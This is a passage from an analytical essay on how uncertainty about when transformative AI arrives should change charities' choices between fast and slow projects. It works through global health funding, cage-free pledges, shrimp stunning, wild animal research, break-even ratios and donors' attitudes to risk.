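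Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) says the fund also prefers grants that do well in the scenarios where progress is needed most. The fund could extend this rule to AI. A clean energy grant adds little in a world where AI soon makes clean energy cheap, so the fund should judge it mainly by what it does in worlds where that never happens. This is a fair reason to plan for slow AI progress, but the reasoning does not apply to a catastrophe, or to an upheaval that stops the grant from working without solving the climate problem.

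Founders Pledge does not appear to have published a view on AI timelines for the fund. It invested about $40 million in 2025 and promised to spend any large influx of money quickly. Johannes Ackva, the fund's manager, says in Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* that large gifts let the fund prepare for a second Trump presidency in 2024 and respond to the Iran energy crisis in 2026.

### What the large health funders have said

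In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommended programmes for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it did so mainly because it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, both from its main donors and from others. It wanted to fund good opportunities while they were still cheap and to help charities grow before the money arrived.

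Coefficient Giving described rapid progress in AI as a secondary factor. It generally expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for health and development aid. A higher chance or earlier date of transformative AI is therefore a reason to spend a fixed budget sooner. It did not publish a date or probability, and it acknowledged that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and Otis Reid, who runs its global health and wellbeing work, have different timelines.

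That argument differs from the one behind the survival curves. Coefficient Giving expects the next decade's aid to be less necessary if AI goes well, but it does not claim that a net handed out today will achieve less. It said it chose GiveWell's programmes because delivering health programmes is easier to expand than advocacy or scientific research, and the results are easier to check. It did not mention speed as a reason, although the programmes mostly produce their benefits quickly.

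Others think AI had a larger role. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) claims that short AI timelines and wealth from AI companies now set the budgets for bednets and vitamin A. The claim about wealth is a plausible inference from Coefficient Giving's remark that much of the future funding depends on "some extremely volatile assets", which the announcement does not name. The claim about timelines goes beyond what Coefficient Giving said. The post's author runs a global health fund that could benefit from some of the advice, and says so.

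Coefficient Giving has put a much smaller sum into studying the question itself. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice to researchers about the June call for proposals, gives the budget as $10 to 30 million and stresses that the money is not for building new AI health tools. Mousa wrote that global health philanthropy has historically assumed the future will be fairly continuous with the past. In the call, Coefficient Giving asks how health funders should prepare for a transformed world and offers to pay for the preparations that look most valuable.

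GiveWell does not appear to have said how it treats AI timelines. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains why its grants may grow from $418 million in 2025 to around $1 billion in 2026. It lists a larger and more experienced research team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower bar for cost-effectiveness, and does not mention AI. GiveWell is not expanding its deworming grants and is helping partners withdraw from some places, but it says this is because continued support there is unlikely to be cost-effective.

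Ambitious Impact, which trains people to start new health and animal charities, also does not appear to have published a policy on AI timelines. Timelines may matter more for it than for GiveWell. A bed net campaign can finish its work within two or three years, whereas a new charity has to hire staff, test its programme and find donors before it helps many people. If that takes five years, the chance that the disruption comes before the charity's main benefits begin is about half under EARLY and a fifth under BROAD.

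## How much do animal welfare projects depend on later decades?

Cage-free pledges can take years to help any hens. Lidl Poland, the country's second-largest retailer, made its pledge in 2016, at the start of a campaign by the charity Anima International. Most of a decade passed before Anima International reported that all of Lidl Poland's eggs were cage-free.

### How long does a cage-free pledge matter?

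In 2024 Anima International paid two outside researchers to estimate how much good its Polish programmes do per dollar, and said it would publish the answer whatever it was. One of them, Saulius Šimčikas, in *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* (2025), worked out how many years of better conditions a typical pledge brings. He used three curves:

- The share of a company's hens that live outside cages if it keeps its promise. This falls slowly, because companies merge, forget old commitments or go back to cheaper farming in a crisis.
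- The share that would live outside cages if nobody had campaigned professionally. This rises, mainly because the European Union may ban cages anyway.
- The chance that the pledge is still relevant. Human extinction, the collapse of society, cultivated meat or hens bred not to suffer could each make it irrelevant.

For each year, Šimčikas subtracted the second curve from the first and multiplied the result by the third. The yearly results added up to 26 years of impact. The difference between the first two curves is the benefit without disruption, b(t), and the third curve roughly corresponds to S(t). The match is not exact, as Vasco Grilo pointed out. If plant-based food cut egg sales by 1%, the relevance curve would fall by 1% even though nothing had disrupted the pledge. Šimčikas agreed that "probability" was a slightly misleading name for the curve.

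In the model, a pledge loses 1.5% of its relevance each year until 2049 and 2.5% a year for the following century, so half is gone after 37 years. Until 2040, the model's curve is almost the same as LATE, the most cautious of the three reference curves. Both are at 86% in 2035, and in 2040 the model's curve is at 80% and LATE is at 78%. But LATE reflects only the arrival of AGI, whereas Šimčikas meant his curve to include every large danger as well as changes in diet.

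Šimčikas based the yearly losses partly on his own intuition and partly on a Metaculus forecast of how many chickens people will slaughter for meat. The forecasters expected about as many in 2052 as now, and 12% as many in 2122. The forecast leaves out futures in which humanity dies out or civilisation collapses, because the question has no answer in those cases. He allowed for them by lowering the 12% to 11%, and later said he could have lowered it more.

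Vaintrob and West redrew the relevance curve to account for AI, and their version falls to half after only nine years. A constant hazard of about 7.4% a year would also halve it in that time. They called their version oversimplified and were unsure how much it would change a charity's priorities.

A rough calculation suggests that a hazard of 7.4% halves the value of a pledge. Šimčikas's shortcut assumes that the average pledge takes effect in 2025 and that an EU ban would have freed the same hens in about 2055, so the pledge makes a difference for thirty years. His yearly losses reduce those thirty years to 24, close to the 26 in the full model. A hazard of 7.4% reduces them to 12. The drop from 37 years to 9 overstates the lost value, because many of the lost years came after the expected ban and were worth little.

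Šimčikas estimated that Anima's future cage-free work in Poland would help 53 hens per dollar, which the new curve lowers to about 27. His estimate in suffering-adjusted days (SADs), an Ambitious Impact unit that accounts for species differences and pain intensity, would fall from 540 per dollar to about 270. Ambitious Impact's bar for a new charity in its 2024 research was 30 SADs per dollar. The comparison is not quite fair, since Ambitious Impact's estimates are more conservative in other ways. Its estimate for cage-free campaigns in the Middle East implies that the effects last only 8.8 years, so an allowance for AI would reduce it less.

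Expecting AI soon also makes some older disagreements less important. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, assumed that a Turkish cage-free campaign brought change forward by 20.5 years. Šimčikas would have assumed about 40, because he saw no way for the change to happen by itself. With a hazard of 7.4% a year, those estimates fall to about 11 and 13 years, and even a pledge that would otherwise last forever counts for only 13.5.

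In its review of 2025, Anima International cites a higher figure from the same study, 1,947 SADs per dollar for its past work in Poland. Although the money is already spent, most of the benefit is still to come because the average pledge took effect only in 2025, so the allowance for AI would roughly halve this figure too. Šimčikas adds that people worked for little or no pay in the early years, which makes the past campaigns look cheaper than new ones could be.

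He also studied work other than pledges. He guessed that blocking a new chicken farm prevents about one year of production, since another farm will usually meet the demand, and that a ban on fur farming would have six years of impact. For chickens raised for meat, almost all the expected benefit came from a 3% chance that slow-growing breeds would become standard in Poland, with an effect lasting 25 years. A single discount for the whole charity would therefore undervalue the farm-blocking programme and overvalue the campaign for slow-growing chickens.

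### Shrimp stunning

An electrical stunner makes shrimp unconscious before slaughter. The Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity, told an evaluator that it usually takes six to eight months after an agreement to deliver a stunner and get it running. Grilo used this estimate in a comment on Vaintrob and West's memo. He assumed a year between the donation and the agreement, then seven months to get the stunner running, so the first shrimp would benefit about 1.6 years after the donation. He assumed the benefit would then last ten years.

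If a donor ignores everything after year 5, about 3.4 of those ten years count, so 34% of the value remains. If the donor ignores everything after year 10, 84% remains. Grilo expects AI to take longer than the memo does and would use a discount rate of about 3% a year. He was checking which of his recommendations he would keep if he shared the memo's timelines. Of the organisations he recommended for work on invertebrates, he would keep only the Shrimp Welfare Project, because the others did research.

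The next table applies the three reference curves to shrimp stunning, two kinds of work on pledges, and wild animal research. It assumes that AI has no lag and that no benefit survives the disruption. The pledge dates follow Šimčikas, who describes a typical pledge as won in 2018 with a 2025 deadline. The twenty years of benefit from wild animal research are only an assumption.

| Project | When the benefit arrives | EARLY | BROAD | LATE |
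|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp stunning | Years 1.6 to 11.6 | 45% | 73% | 89% |
| Enforcing a pledge that is already due | Years 0 to 30 | 28% | 51% | 75% |
| Winning a new pledge | Years 7 to 37 | 14% | 36% | 64% |
| Research on wild animals | Years 20 to 40 | 9% | 26% | 52% |

Shrimp stunning, the usual example of a fast animal project, loses more than half its value under EARLY because it takes a decade to deliver all its benefit, even though it starts quickly. Anima's current cage-free work in Poland, which aims to make companies keep pledges they have already made, retains far more of its value than a campaign that starts from nothing in another country.

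For a donor comparing shrimp with hens, how to weigh brief, extreme pain is a much larger uncertainty than AI. The adjustment for AI improves the case for stunning relative to enforcing pledges by a factor of 1.6 under EARLY and 1.4 under BROAD. In SADs, one second of excruciating pain equals 12 seconds of disabling pain, which is bad enough to rule out any enjoyment. Šimčikas asked people to make the same trade-off, and based on the median of 43 usable responses, he treats one second of excruciating pain as equal to an hour of disabling pain. With his weights, the Shrimp Welfare Project's stunning work does about 500 times as much good per dollar as future cage-free work in Poland. Measured in SADs, the cage-free work scores slightly higher than another charity's shrimp stunning, at 540 to 481.

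### Research on wild animals

Research on wild animals has to go through several stages before it can help them. Scientists first need to find out which species can suffer and how to measure the welfare of animals that can run away. They can then measure how well wild animals live now. After that, they have to learn to predict what a change will do, including its effects on other species in the same place. Finally, someone who manages land or wildlife has to act on the findings. Wild Animal Initiative expects about twenty years to pass before decision-makers take the field's advice seriously.

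Such a long chain would be fragile even without AI. If each of the four stages had an 80% chance of success, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. The last stage may also become harder as the science improves. Conservationists and animal rights advocates both generally prefer to leave wild animals alone, with exceptions such as culling one species to protect another. Wild Animal Initiative gets along with both groups now, partly because there are few practical proposals to argue about.

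Suppose a research programme has a 5% chance each year of failing for ordinary reasons, such as losing its main funder. Its chance of surviving such risks for twenty years is 36%. Under BROAD, the chance that AI has not disrupted the world by then is 34%, so the ordinary risks and the AI risk are about equally serious. The chance of escaping both is 12%. A donor could improve the odds as much by securing the programme's funding as by finding a programme less exposed to AI.

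Wild Animal Initiative thinks that with AI, problems it had expected to take 50 to 100 years might take only a few. It expects theory and computer modelling to speed up before fieldwork does, because current AI cannot collect blood from animals in a forest. In *The impacts of AI on animal advocacy* (Taylor, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a set of interviews from Animal Charity Evaluators, the Wild Animal Initiative researcher Janire Castellano Bueno says labelling animal behaviour in video can take hundreds of hours, and that AI can speed this up dramatically by picking out the relevant clips. People still have to film the animals and know which behaviours indicate distress.

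Wild Animal Initiative therefore suggests doing more physiological experiments now and leaving some of the modelling to future AI. Delaying the modelling would do little harm if transformative AI arrives in a year but great harm if it takes a century, since animals that better models could have helped in the meantime would go without that help. Some questions should not wait even if AI would answer them faster, because the later stages cannot begin without a reliable measure of welfare for at least one species.

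The charity put only a 5% chance on AI shortening the work enough to make building an academic field a mistake. This was partly because a field gives the subject legitimacy as well as researchers, and officials may ignore good findings if they have never heard of wild animal welfare. For people who expect transformative AI within twenty years, the charity prefers a mixture of research that helps animals before then, research that builds the field and research that prepares people to use AI well. It had no official view on timelines when it wrote this. The mixture could include a few projects that would be much faster than the table suggests, because the science behind wildlife fertility control and better pest control is closer to practical use.

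The persistence factor may also be higher for this research than for pledges. Vaintrob and West think people may keep wild animals out of love for nature even after farm animals are gone, and consider them the most likely source of animal suffering in a transformed world. A factor of 0.25 would raise the research's remaining value from 9% to 31% under EARLY, and from 26% to 44% under BROAD. But a factor that high also requires that AI would not soon have made the same findings by itself, which is more likely for field measurements than for theory.

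### Cultivated meat and the law

AI could make cultivated meat cheaper by helping scientists choose cells and design equipment, but there is little evidence so far that it has. *What could AI mean for animals?*, from a newsletter on farm animal welfare, says it is hard to tell whether AI has improved companies' products or only their pitches to investors. AI works best with large amounts of data, but very little exists for most alternative protein ingredients, and start-ups protect much of it with patents and trade secrets.

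In August 2026 Conrad used cultivated meat as an example of how early AI can make a slow project more attractive. He argued that advocacy on policy and regulation looks better if one expects AI to speed up the research, because the law would then hold cultivated meat back more than the science would. Even if AI solves the science, a company will still need permission to sell its meat, factories to grow it and customers willing to eat it.

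A Rethink Priorities researcher conceded to a reader that building factories was not the main obstacle to cultivated meat, but still thought laws and habits might stop companies from investing in factories at all. A company is unlikely to build a hundred factories for a food that shops can't sell. The researcher also wondered whether companies might instead build so many factories that cultivated meat would become far cheaper than meat from animals, and the low price would quickly change people's habits. In both cases the law matters early, before anyone knows what most shoppers will choose.

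As a made-up example, suppose a campaign prevents a ban on cultivated meat. This helps animals only if the meat becomes cheap while such laws still have force. Without rapid progress in AI, a planner might give that a 10% chance by 2040. With rapid progress, the chance of cheap meat might be 50%, which would make the campaign five times as valuable if the parliaments and food regulators that give the law its force survived. But rapid progress could also eliminate those institutions. If they survive in only a third of the futures with cheap meat, the 50% falls to 17% and the campaign is 1.7 times as valuable as it would be without rapid progress. If they survive in fewer than one in five, rapid progress makes the campaign less valuable.

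In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris suggests that organisations could move from diet or welfare campaigns to campaigns for the acceptance of cultivated meat. He quotes a warning that an EU-wide ban on it could last for decades, and notes that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to have an effect. If political campaigns are at least as slow, starting one against the ban only after a scientific breakthrough makes cultivated meat cheap would leave the ban in place during the first years when that meat could have replaced farms.

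Advocates disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to precision livestock farming, which uses cameras, sensors and software to manage animals. One of the Rethink Priorities researchers argued that efforts to outlaw the harmful techniques look a lot better if AI is going to make factory farms more efficient in this way. Vaintrob and West recommended against such campaigns because the laws would take years to win and AI might transform farming again soon afterwards. They are probably right under EARLY, where a law that takes five years to pass has only a 50% chance of passing before the disruption. The case is much closer under BROAD, where the chance is 80%. A cultivated meat law has one advantage over both kinds of farm regulation: it could help to end the farms before the disruption instead of only improving them until then.

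### New goals and earlier dates

Some advocates have proposed changing the movement's goals as well as its projects. Max Taylor (2025), in *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?*, wrote that he had been working towards ending factory farming and building a strong community of wild animal advocates by 2100. Assuming a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, he suggested aiming instead for advanced AI, and the people who control it, to act in line with animals' interests by 2030. He would still do some work in case AGI takes much longer, and try to choose projects that serve both purposes.

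The new date is a deadline for gaining influence, not a forecast that AGI will come in 2030. Under BROAD, there is an 80% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the start of 2031, so a movement that dropped all its later goals would give up a great deal. Taylor avoids this partly because many of his suggestions would take effect whether AGI comes soon or much later. He argues that relationships with AI companies, and factories and other infrastructure for alternative proteins, could still be useful if AGI took decades. One reader, Tristan Katz, doubted that advocates know enough to choose, and said they were largely clueless about how AGI would affect animals.

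Another commenter on Taylor's post drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar timelines. The commenter argued that if AI changes the world massively within ten years, many methods that work today will stop working, so charities should use the proven ones as fast as they can. Harris considers this a valid response but likes it least of the options he lists. He thinks that abolishing factory farming before transformative AI arrives would affect the far future much more than relieving suffering over the next few years, and that a movement that pursued only quick results would be less likely to achieve abolition. This argument holds only if abolition has a persistence factor well above zero. Harris expects the effects to last and to be good, but he grants that anyone who thinks they are unpredictable should choose the quick results.

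Animal Charity Evaluators says in its *Responsible AI Usage Policy* that it follows developments in AI to inform its evaluations and grants, but it does not appear to have published a discount for late benefits. Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities, interviewed by Taylor and colleagues, finds projects with long timelines increasingly risky. She now asks whether a project would still matter if farms became highly automated, which she calls "AI resilience". This is a useful first question, but a project can pass that test and still deliver its benefits too late.

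Putting numbers on such questions is harder. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions* gives a draft list of possible effects for all 27 kinds of project on Animal Charity Evaluators' list, but deliberately does not estimate how likely they are. In 2025, Sentient Futures, formerly AI for Animals, was preparing a war game to see how different projects might turn out for animals as AGI arrived. Until it knew more, it considered building a network of skilled people a fairly safe choice, because they could act quickly once a promising project appeared.

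Rethink Priorities, which advises donors, plans to expand its animal welfare team in 2027, partly to study priorities that transformative AI is creating. The large funders of animal charities do not appear to have published their own timeline or discount rate. In 2025 Vaintrob and West advised that the field did not yet need radical change, and at the end of that year Anima International still described its cage-free programme as its most important.

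## When is a slow project still better than a fast one?

Without disruption, the animal charity's research would help ten times as many animals as the equipment. Whether that is enough to favor the research depends on the break-even ratio, which is how many times as much a slow project must achieve without disruption to equal a fast one in expectation.

In the simplest case, the fast project pays off at once and the slow project gives its whole benefit at a single date, T. Call the fast project's benefit F and the slow project's benefit B. The slow project has a chance S(T) of reaching its payoff undisturbed, so if nothing survives a disruption, its expected benefit is B × S(T). The projects are equal when B × S(T) = F, which gives:

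Break-even ratio = B / F = 1 / S(T)

Under EARLY, a payoff in January 2037 has a 24% chance of coming before the disruption, so the slow project must achieve about 4.2 times as much as the fast one. Under BROAD, a payoff in 2038 has a 50% chance, so the slow project must achieve twice as much.

If a fraction f of the benefit persists after the disruption, the ratio becomes 1 / [S(T) + (1 − S(T)) × f]. When f is 0.25, a ratio of 4.2 falls to 2.3 and a ratio of 2 falls to 1.6.

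| Payoff at the start of | EARLY, factor 0 | EARLY, factor 0.25 | BROAD, factor 0 | BROAD, factor 0.25 | LATE, factor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2037 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2040 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 2050 | 10 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2060 | 14 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

A positive persistence factor sets an upper limit on the ratio. If a quarter of the benefit persists, even a slow project that is certain to be disrupted keeps a quarter of its value, so it never has to achieve more than four times as much as the fast project. If none of the benefit persists, the ratio has no upper limit. For people who expect AI early, persistence therefore matters most when a project is very slow.

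For a project whose benefits are spread over many years, the remaining share of its benefit replaces S(T). The charity's research keeps 11% of its benefit under EARLY, 31% under BROAD and 61% under LATE, so to match the equipment it has to help 9.1, 3.2 or 1.6 times as many animals. If it helps ten times as many, it does better than the equipment under all three curves, though only slightly under EARLY. If the fast project also loses some of its value, the required ratio is the fast project's remaining share divided by the slow project's.

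In a comment on *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, Ben West compared a tactic that saves five animals a year for ten years with one that saves four a year indefinitely. The first saves more animals if farming becomes irrelevant in ten years (50 versus 40), but the second saves more if that takes twenty years (80 versus 50). West argued that tactics that only delay a harm, such as holding up a farm's construction, look relatively better when time is short.

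The lasting tactic does better when the planner uses a whole curve instead of a single date. EARLY has a median disruption date about five years away, and a planner who treated that as a deadline would choose the ten-year tactic, which would save 25 animals while the lasting tactic would save 20. But over the next thirty years, the lasting tactic saves about 34 animals in expectation under EARLY and the ten-year tactic about 28, because EARLY includes a small chance of a late disruption.

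### How large a lead do slow projects have?

On Ord's timelines, a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its value, so it has to be only 25% better than the best fast alternative to break even.

Ord hesitated to write his earlier book, *The Precipice*, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he now counts it among the best things he has done. For a while afterwards he believed there was no time to write another, but he has since decided that he gave this argument too much weight.

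He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He gives no data for this guess, which he bases on his observation that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

If its benefits are five to ten years away, a slow project has to be between 1.25 and about 1.8 times as good as the fast alternative to break even under BROAD, and between 2 and about 3.7 times as good under EARLY. A project three times as good would be the better choice throughout that range under BROAD, but under EARLY only if it produced its benefits within about eight years. Ord's guess of "half the time" is plausible for someone who shares his timelines and has a few outstanding options, but it would be too optimistic for someone choosing between projects of similar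 quality.

The guess may not apply to a malaria charity. Ord took into account that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which gives people in that field an extra reason to act quickly. A malaria charity may have no such reason, so more of its slow projects could remain the best option. But it has few projects that can grow the way Giving What We Can did, which Ord and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as he would have done by giving alone.

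### Shrimp stunning or wild animal research?

A short draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 applied this reasoning to animal charities. Its author had heard several donors and advocates say that they now prioritize fast projects because of AI. The author had said the same, but had come to think that AI does not settle whether fast projects should come first.

The author doubted that many people put the chance of ten years without very significant change below 10%. At 10%, according to the draft, a slow project should still be better if it is worth more than five times as much as a fast one. The correct threshold is ten times (1 / 0.10) if AI does not affect the fast project. It is five only if the fast project also loses about half its value.

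A loss of half is realistic for shrimp stunning, the draft's main example of a fast project, which keeps only 45% of its value under EARLY. Elsewhere the author assumes that AI is less than 90% likely to change everything relevant to animals within twenty years. If the 10% chance of no change applies to twenty years instead of ten, and the hazard is constant, stunning keeps 49% of its value and a benefit that arrives in year 20 keeps 10%, so the break-even ratio is five after all.

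However, wild animal research, the slow project in the comparison, is unlikely to deliver all its benefits in year 20. If they are spread over the following twenty years, the research keeps only about 4% of its value at the same hazard, and it has to achieve nearly thirteen times as much as stunning.

The three reference curves give less extreme results. With the timings in the previous section, the research must achieve 5 times as much as stunning under EARLY, 2.8 times under BROAD and 1.7 times under LATE. The author estimated overall that AI improves the case for fast projects, compared with slower ones, by a factor of perhaps three or four. That lies between the results for BROAD and EARLY, so the mistake about the break-even figure has little effect on the conclusion.

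Wild animal research may not have a large enough lead over shrimp stunning to begin with. The author was unsure how much good either project does, but thought that even without AI, shrimp stunning does not look massively worse than projects that take ten or twenty years, because so much can go wrong in that time. With an ordinary failure risk of 5% a year, research that pays off in year 20 must achieve 2.8 times as much as an immediate project to match it, and adding the AI risk under BROAD raises that to about 8. A charity whose estimate of the research already allows for ordinary failures should count only the AI risk.

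Another reason the draft gives to favour fast projects is that few funders are trying hard to get quick results, so unusually good opportunities may remain. This reason has little to do with the ratio.

### Why some donors prefer the fast project anyway

Suppose a slow project has a 5% chance of working and, if it works, would help thirty times as many animals as a fast project. It would need to help only twenty times as many to break even, so it is the better choice in expectation. Many donors would still refuse it because their money would almost certainly achieve nothing.

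Philosophers call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference a person makes as how much better the outcome is than it would have been if the person had done nothing. Someone who is risk-averse about that difference would rather be sure of helping 100 animals than take an even chance of helping 200 or none.

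The attitude can raise the break-even ratio a great deal. A donor might value a project by the square root of the number of animals it helps, so that helping four times as many is only twice as good. For this donor, the slow project equals the fast one when S(T) × √B = √F, which makes the break-even ratio 1 / S(T)². The ratio rises from 2 to 4 for a payoff in 2038 under BROAD, from 4.2 to 17 for one in January 2037 under EARLY, and from 20 to 400 for the project with a 5% chance.

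Risk aversion about the state of the world as a whole could not justify these figures, because one project changes total animal suffering by only a tiny fraction, whether it succeeds or fails. The risk looks large only when measured against the donor's own contribution.

Greaves and colleagues argue that this is not pure benevolence, because it can lead a donor to choose the option that is worse for the beings the donor wants to help. The example below adapts one of theirs to the choice between a fast and a slow animal project. Suppose AI has an even chance of shrinking factory farming by itself. The table shows how many animals, in millions, AI and the donor spare in total.

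| | AI shrinks factory farming | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| The donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The donor funds the fast project | 20 | 10 |
| The donor funds the slow project | 10 | 30 |

The fast project is equally likely to help 10 million or 20 million animals escape, and the slow project is equally likely to help 10 million or 30 million. The slow project is therefore at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and it is hard to see how anyone who cared only about the animals could prefer the fast project.

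By contrast, a donor who looks only at the difference each project makes chooses the fast one under the square-root rule. The fast project spares 10 million for certain, so it scores √10, or about 3.2. The slow project has an even chance of sparing 30 million or none, so it scores half of √30, or about 2.7.

The objection depends on the slow project doing its good in the worse of the two futures. This is realistic if AI would otherwise solve the problem, because the research then matters only if AI fails to help. But if the disruption is a catastrophe, the slow project does its good in the better future, the one without the disruption. The world could then end up worse after the slow project than it ever could after the fast one, so the slow project would not dominate.

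A second objection is that people who are averse to making no difference can do worse as a group. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both people choose it, exactly one of the two projects succeeds. Anyone sufficiently averse to making no difference will choose the safe project. If both do, they save four lives and cause two small harms, when taking the risk together would certainly have saved four lives and done no harm.

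This argument is stronger for ordinary risks, which are largely independent across projects. If a thousand donors each fund a research team with a one in ten chance of success, about a hundred teams will succeed, and a benevolent donor should not care whose team is among them. The argument is weaker for AI because it could make all thousand slow projects fail together.

People might care about the difference they make because they want their own lives to be meaningful. Greaves and colleagues doubt that this is coherent when the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence. However, people react the same way to other people's choices. If a large funder moved millions from feeding malnourished children to helping insects that had a 1% chance of being able to suffer, onlookers might object that the money had almost certainly done nothing, without worrying about whether the funder's life had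 meaning.

Favouring projects that will probably work could also be a sensible rule in practice, even for someone who cares only about results, because a charity knows far more about the effect of its own project than about the condition of the whole world. But the rule is hard to apply consistently, because almost any project has some chance of doing harm, and a donor who was very averse to causing harm might end up doing nothing.

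Slow projects also put off people who dislike bets with unknown odds (ambiguity aversion). Nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of an undisturbed 2045 is 12% or 35%, whereas trials and repeated campaigns give a fairly good estimate of the odds that a bed net will work. Greaves and colleagues think that ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes can avoid the first objection but not the second. Two people could each choose a bet with known odds even though they would certainly have saved more lives if both had taken the bet with unknown odds.

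Some philosophers think donors can reasonably avoid risk or ambiguity instead of maximising expected value, and Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* examines how such attitudes change the choice of cause. A donor who takes that view can reasonably demand more than the break-even ratio from a slow project. This extra demand comes from the donor's attitude to risk, so someone with the same AI timeline need not share it.

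### Feedback, delays and disappointing estimates

The break-even ratio compares a single fast project with a single slow one, but a charity can repeat a fast project and improve it. Suppose a fast project comes in two versions, one sparing 100,000 animals a year and the other 50,000, and the charity does not know which is which. If it never finds out, it can split its budget between them and spare 75,000 a year, or 375,000 over five years. If the first year's results show which version is better, it can put all its money into that one for the remaining four years and spare 475,000 in total. Feedback makes the fast project 27% better, so a break-even ratio of 2 rises to about 2.5.

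What a charity learns from a project is worth less if disruption from AGI comes soon, because the charity has fewer years to use it. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* therefore recommends a shift from exploring new ideas to using the ones that already work, and from academic research to quicker and rougher studies.

Slow projects also tend to finish late. If a payoff slips from 2031 to 2033, the break-even ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.4 under BROAD and from 2 to 2.7 under EARLY. A planner with a range of possible dates should average the survival probabilities for those dates before calculating the ratio.

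Even projects that seem fast can have hidden delays. Beef cattle in the United States usually live 18 to 22 months, so if people eat less beef this year, farmers may not raise fewer cattle until the year after next. A farmer who agrees to remove cages often waits until the current hens reach the end of their laying lives. Slower-growing chickens can take years to replace fast-growing ones because breeders first have to build up the great-grandparent, grandparent and parent flocks. A commenter who works on corporate campaigns replied that breeders have already done much of this, and that expansion now takes only a year or two. This correction matters because the break-even ratio depends on how long a project would take if it started now.

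The hardest problem is that the slow project's advantage is an estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that a planner who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. Picking the highest estimate favours options that happened to be overestimated as well as options that are good.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. In a 2007 correction to some of the paper's other figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. The problem is therefore smallest when one project really is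 far better than the rest.

Speculative slow projects are especially likely to be overestimated, since there is little evidence to correct an optimistic estimate. As a made-up example, suppose a funder considers a hundred slow projects. Without disruption, ten would achieve ten times as much as the best fast project, and the other ninety would achieve the same amount as it. If the funder's evaluators classify 80% of each group correctly, they will label 26 projects as ten times better, 8 correctly and 18 wrongly. Without disruption, those 26 projects would achieve on average only 3.8 times as much as the fast one.

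If those projects pay off in 2038, their ratio is still well above the break-even ratio of 2 under BROAD. Under EARLY, the break-even ratio for a payoff in January 2037 is 4.2, so the funder should choose the fast project, even though the evaluators' figure of ten seemed more than high enough.

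## Which timeline scenarios decide the choice?

The most likely scenario can have little effect on which project a charity should choose, if the projects would turn out almost equally well in it. For example, EARLY puts a 35% chance on disruption between January 2029 and January 2033, more than in any other presidential term, but a charity that accepts EARLY may not be able to choose between its projects by planning for those four years alone.

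A scenario's decision value is its probability multiplied by the difference in benefit between the options if it occurs. These values add up across all scenarios to the difference in expected benefit between the options, so they show how much each scenario contributes to one option's lead.

Suppose a health charity can pay either for bed nets or for a programme that gradually builds up rural clinics. The nets would avert 10 deaths no matter when AGI arrives, because they would have their full effect before then. The clinics would avert more deaths the later AGI arrives.

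| When the disruption comes | Chance under EARLY | Deaths averted by nets | Deaths averted by clinics | Clinics minus nets | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 10 | 0 | −10 | −2.8 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 10 | 5 | −5 | −1.75 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 10 | 20 | +10 | +1.3 |
| Later | 24% | 10 | 50 | +40 | +9.6 |
| Total | 100% | | | | +6.35 |

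The clinics avert 6.35 more deaths in expectation, but only because of the last period, which has less than a one in four chance. If they averted only 20 deaths in that period, its decision value would fall to 2.4, and the clinics would instead avert 0.85 fewer deaths in expectation.

A charity that chooses the clinics has a 63% chance of later finding out that the nets would have averted more deaths. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that choosing a plan to minimise regret is a common mistake about timelines. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but feeling foolish would not mean they had made the wrong choice in expectation.

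### Which estimate deserves more research?

The charity could spend its research time on AI forecasts or on how well the clinics would perform in the 2040s. It would gain nothing from forecasting whether disruption is likelier before 2029 or between 2029 and 2033. Even if the whole 63% chance of disruption before 2033 fell before 2029, the clinics would still lead by 4.6 prevented deaths.

The number of deaths that the clinics avert in the last period matters more, because nets are the better choice if it is below about 23.5. If the charity thinks that 20 and 50 are equally likely, the clinics avert 12.75 deaths on average, so it should choose them. A study that revealed the true figure would let the charity switch to nets if it was 20, which would raise the expected total to about 13.2.

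Whether the charity also needs a better estimate of the chance of late disruption depends on that same figure:

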